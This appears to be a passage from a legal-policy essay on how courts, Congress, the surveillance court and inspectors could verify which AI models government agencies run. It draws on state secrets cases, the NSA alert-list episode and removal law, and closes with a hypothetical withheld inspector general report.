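A vendor has standing to sue when the government punishes it, as Anthropic showed. Criminal defendants have more leverage than most people. Prosecutors must tell a defendant if they plan to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance. Under a 1980 law on classified evidence, a judge can also dismiss charges if the government won't disclose secrets that the defense needs. But the duty to notify doesn't cover the model that sorted through the surveillance results, and it doesn't apply when officials compile a file on someone they never prosecute.

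### State secrets

A plaintiff with standing can still lose to the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department has to claim the privilege personally. If the case can't proceed without the evidence, the judge dismisses it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over surveillance of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court found that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to continue, but ended the case because the NSA couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets.

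The modern form of the state secrets privilege dates from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A judge who had read it might well have rejected the Air Force's claim, although its contents don't prove that the claim was dishonest.

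The state secrets privilege can also hurt vendors. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the government and two contractors disputed who was to blame for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court held that if secrets prevent a court from judging a defense, it should generally leave both sides where they were. If a vendor accused the Pentagon of breaking a secret contract, the courts might be unable to decide who was right.

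A judge can struggle to find out in open court which models agencies use. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Lin asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude. She thought that if they had, it would be hard to believe the government feared sabotage. According to Parloff (2026), the government's lawyer objected that the question called for confidential information about national security tools, said he wasn't authorized to answer that day, and asked for a week. Anthropic's lawyer suggested discussing it privately but didn't want to delay the ruling.

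The government's lawyer also argued for deference to the officials responsible for these systems. An agency can take a rifle apart to check that it meets its specifications, he said, but it can't do that with a frontier model. This opacity is the inner part of Deeks's double black box. If the department can't tell what is inside a model, judges have reason to be cautious both about overruling the department and about accepting its assurances.

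### Clearances and information requests

Judges don't need security clearances, but the experts who might help them do. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base had lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of that refusal. Courts have since been extremely reluctant to second-guess agencies' clearance decisions. They can still hear some constitutional claims, as the Court held the same year in *Webster v. Doe*, a case about a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed.

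An agency could therefore get rid of a troublesome inspector by revoking her clearance. She would struggle to show a court that the stated reason was a pretext, particularly if the evidence was secret.

*Egan* left Congress some room to act, because the Court said that judges stay out of national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could try to give an inspector access by law and let a judge review any attempt to revoke that access. The executive would point to another part of the opinion, which traces the president's control over secrets to the Constitution rather than to any statute.

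Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act without showing an injury. A judge can read the disputed pages privately and order their release, but usually gives great weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why they are secret. The agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit can make an agency release contracts, as The Intercept's did, but it can't make the agency test a model. The Act covers only records that an agency already has, so a judge can't order the agency to compute a hash. If Congress created a registry, its entries would be records, and requesters could at least ask for them.

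### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already supervises secret systems. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice selects its eleven members from among ordinary federal judges. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side, but since 2015 they have been able to call on a list of outsiders with security clearances, some of whom have technical expertise.

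In 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Its main condition was that analysts search them only with phone numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that its computers checked against new records every day. It told the court that it had reasonable grounds to link these numbers to terrorism too.

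This was false. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned how the list worked and told the court that only 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers, about 11%, had approval. The NSA's director explained that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguards had never worked effectively. On March 2 he ordered the NSA to get the court's approval for each number before searching, unless there was an immediate threat to life.

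The NSA reviewed the whole system and found more violations. That September, after the agency made changes, the court let it approve numbers itself again. The public learned of this in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a freedom-of-information suit.

In 2011, Judge John Bates found that the NSA had misdescribed how it collected internet traffic and had been gathering tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that this was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major program in less than three years. He ruled part of the program unlawful and gave the government 30 days to fix it or stop. The NSA tightened its rules and later deleted the older data.

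The court could impose these orders because the NSA needed its permission to continue the phone records program, which came up for renewal about every 90 days. Congress could create a similar requirement for models that read Americans' messages. A judge would approve a list of hashes for 90 days, and the agency would need new approval to change the list or extend it.

However, the court had no inspectors of its own, so it relied on the NSA's account of its computers for almost three years. It learned that the account was wrong only because government lawyers reported it. Attestations or sealed nightly hashes would have given Walton something to compare with the NSA's description. The episode also suggests that a report about a model can be false without any conspiracy, because the person who signs it may not know what is running on a complicated network.

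### How far Congress can condition the president's tools

A president might refuse to obey a verification law, citing his authority as commander in chief. John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, is a prominent defender of this kind of authority. In *The Powers of War and Peace* (2005), he argues that the president directs the use of force and that Congress's main check is its control of funding. In a 2003 memo for the Pentagon, he wrote that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could direct troop movements on a battlefield. The Justice Department later withdrew the memo.

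The basic argument is sensible, because war is unpredictable and 535 legislators can't decide which tool a headquarters should use on a particular night. If a statute disabled a targeting system because an inspector arrived late, soldiers might die. The Constitution gives one person command of the military partly to avoid such situations.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, fund them and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". David Barron and Martin Lederman found in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008) that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the founding, and that presidents had mostly not claimed a right to ignore its rules. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for following the president's orders to seize ships sailing from French ports, because Congress had authorized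 seizures only of ships sailing to them. The Court did not uphold a president's open defiance of a statute in foreign affairs until 2015, in a dispute over whether passports could list Israel as the birthplace of people born in Jerusalem.

Congress seems to have the stronger case for requiring the Pentagon to record each model's hash and let someone check it. Such a requirement is much closer to testing a weapon before buying it, which Congress already requires for major programs, than to directing a battle. Congress's case is strongest for models that read Americans' messages inside the United States, where the Fourth Amendment applies and Congress has regulated surveillance for decades. It is weakest for a rule that would shut off a system in combat.

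### What removal law means for an inspector

Even if Congress can require an inspection, it can't easily protect the inspector from being fired by the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't give that protection to the single head of a powerful agency. It recognized exceptions for expert commissions with several members and little executive power, and for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. In May 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, on whether to overrule the 1935 case on which the exception for commissions is based.

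The exception for lower-ranking officers matters more here than what happens to commissions. It might cover an inspector who only examines machines and writes reports, but almost certainly not one who could switch off a military system, because that is a substantial executive power.

Congress could put the inspector in GAO, where the president couldn't dismiss her. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that GAO's head couldn't make binding decisions about budget cuts, because Congress can remove him and so can't give him executive power. So a GAO inspector could report a mismatch but not order the agency to fix it. A law that cut off a model's funding whenever GAO found a mismatch might fail for the same reason.

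A safer design would separate the finding from the order. GAO or an inspector general would report whether the hashes matched, and funding for the model would expire every six months unless Congress renewed it. Congress would then decide whether to keep funding the model through an ordinary spending vote. The process would be slow and political, and a busy Congress might renew the funding without reading the report, but it would be hard to challenge in court.

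### A report the president wants to withhold

Suppose that on March 3 the Pentagon inspector general's office finds an unlisted model at a defense intelligence agency. The logs show that officials used it to search Americans' messages that the NSA had collected under the surveillance court's rules. The inspector general tells the defense secretary the same day. The president orders the secretary to stop the investigation and withhold the report.

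The secretary has seven days to send Congress the inspector general's report of a serious problem. If he formally stops the investigation, the inspector general has 30 days to give notice, and the secretary then has 30 days to give his reasons. The inspector general could also file an urgent concern herself, which should reach the intelligence committees within 21 days.

| Who must hear | By when | What they can compel |
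|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary | Immediately | He can have the model switched off, unless the president overrules him |
| Armed services and oversight committees | March 10 for the report; April 2 for notice that the secretary stopped the work; May 2 for his reasons | Testimony and documents by subpoena, if a majority agrees |
| Intelligence committees | "Promptly" if the activity was illegal; March 24 if the inspector files an urgent concern | The same |
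| Surveillance court | Immediately, if officials broke its rules or had misdescribed the system to it | Sworn explanations, and orders to stop using the data or delete it |
| Attorney general | "Expeditiously", if the inspector general suspects a crime | A criminal investigation, which the president could try to end |
| GAO, the vendor, the people searched and the public | Never | GAO can request records but probably can't sue for them |

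The secretary would probably miss the March 10 deadline, since the president has ordered him to. Presidents of both parties have claimed the power to control which secrets reach Congress. When President Clinton signed the 1998 law on urgent concerns, he said that it did not limit this power. The secretary could also hold back the inspector's complaint, as an acting director of national intelligence did for weeks in 2019. The law lets an employee go straight to the committees if the inspector general rejects her complaint, but it is unclear about what she may do if the secretary holds it back.

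The notice due on April 2 is harder to stop because it comes from the inspector general. He could tell the committees in a single page, without revealing any secrets, that the secretary had blocked an investigation. The president could dismiss him first, but that would also alert Congress.

The committees could then subpoena the report. If the president claimed executive privilege, they could hold the secretary in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold documents on the president's orders. The committees could also sue, but that can take years. When the House tried to make former White House counsel Don McGahn testify, more than two years passed between the subpoena in April 2019 and his interview in June 2021. An agency can replace a model in a few minutes, and it would have erased the evidence long before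 such a case ended unless somebody had preserved the drives.

The surveillance court could act fastest. Its rules require the government to correct a false statement or report a violation immediately, and a judge could then bar the agency from using the messages within days. But the court would depend on the same executive branch to report on itself, and the president's order might also cover the Justice Department lawyers who deal with the court. The risk of professional discipline for a lawyer who knew about the model and stayed silent offers some protection. The court would have no role if the messages came from a commercial data broker or from overseas interception outside its authority.

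The people whose messages the officials searched couldn't do much, because they would need the report to prove their injury and the president has withheld it.

Congress can release classified information without going to court or getting the executive's consent. The Senate's rules let its intelligence committee propose a release, and if the president objects, the full Senate can vote to release the information anyway. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a memo about surveillance of a Trump campaign adviser, though the president agreed to that release. A single member who knew about the model could also describe it in a speech on the floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee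 meeting in 1971. The chamber could still punish the member, and the inspector who had found the model would not have the same immunity if she spoke out.
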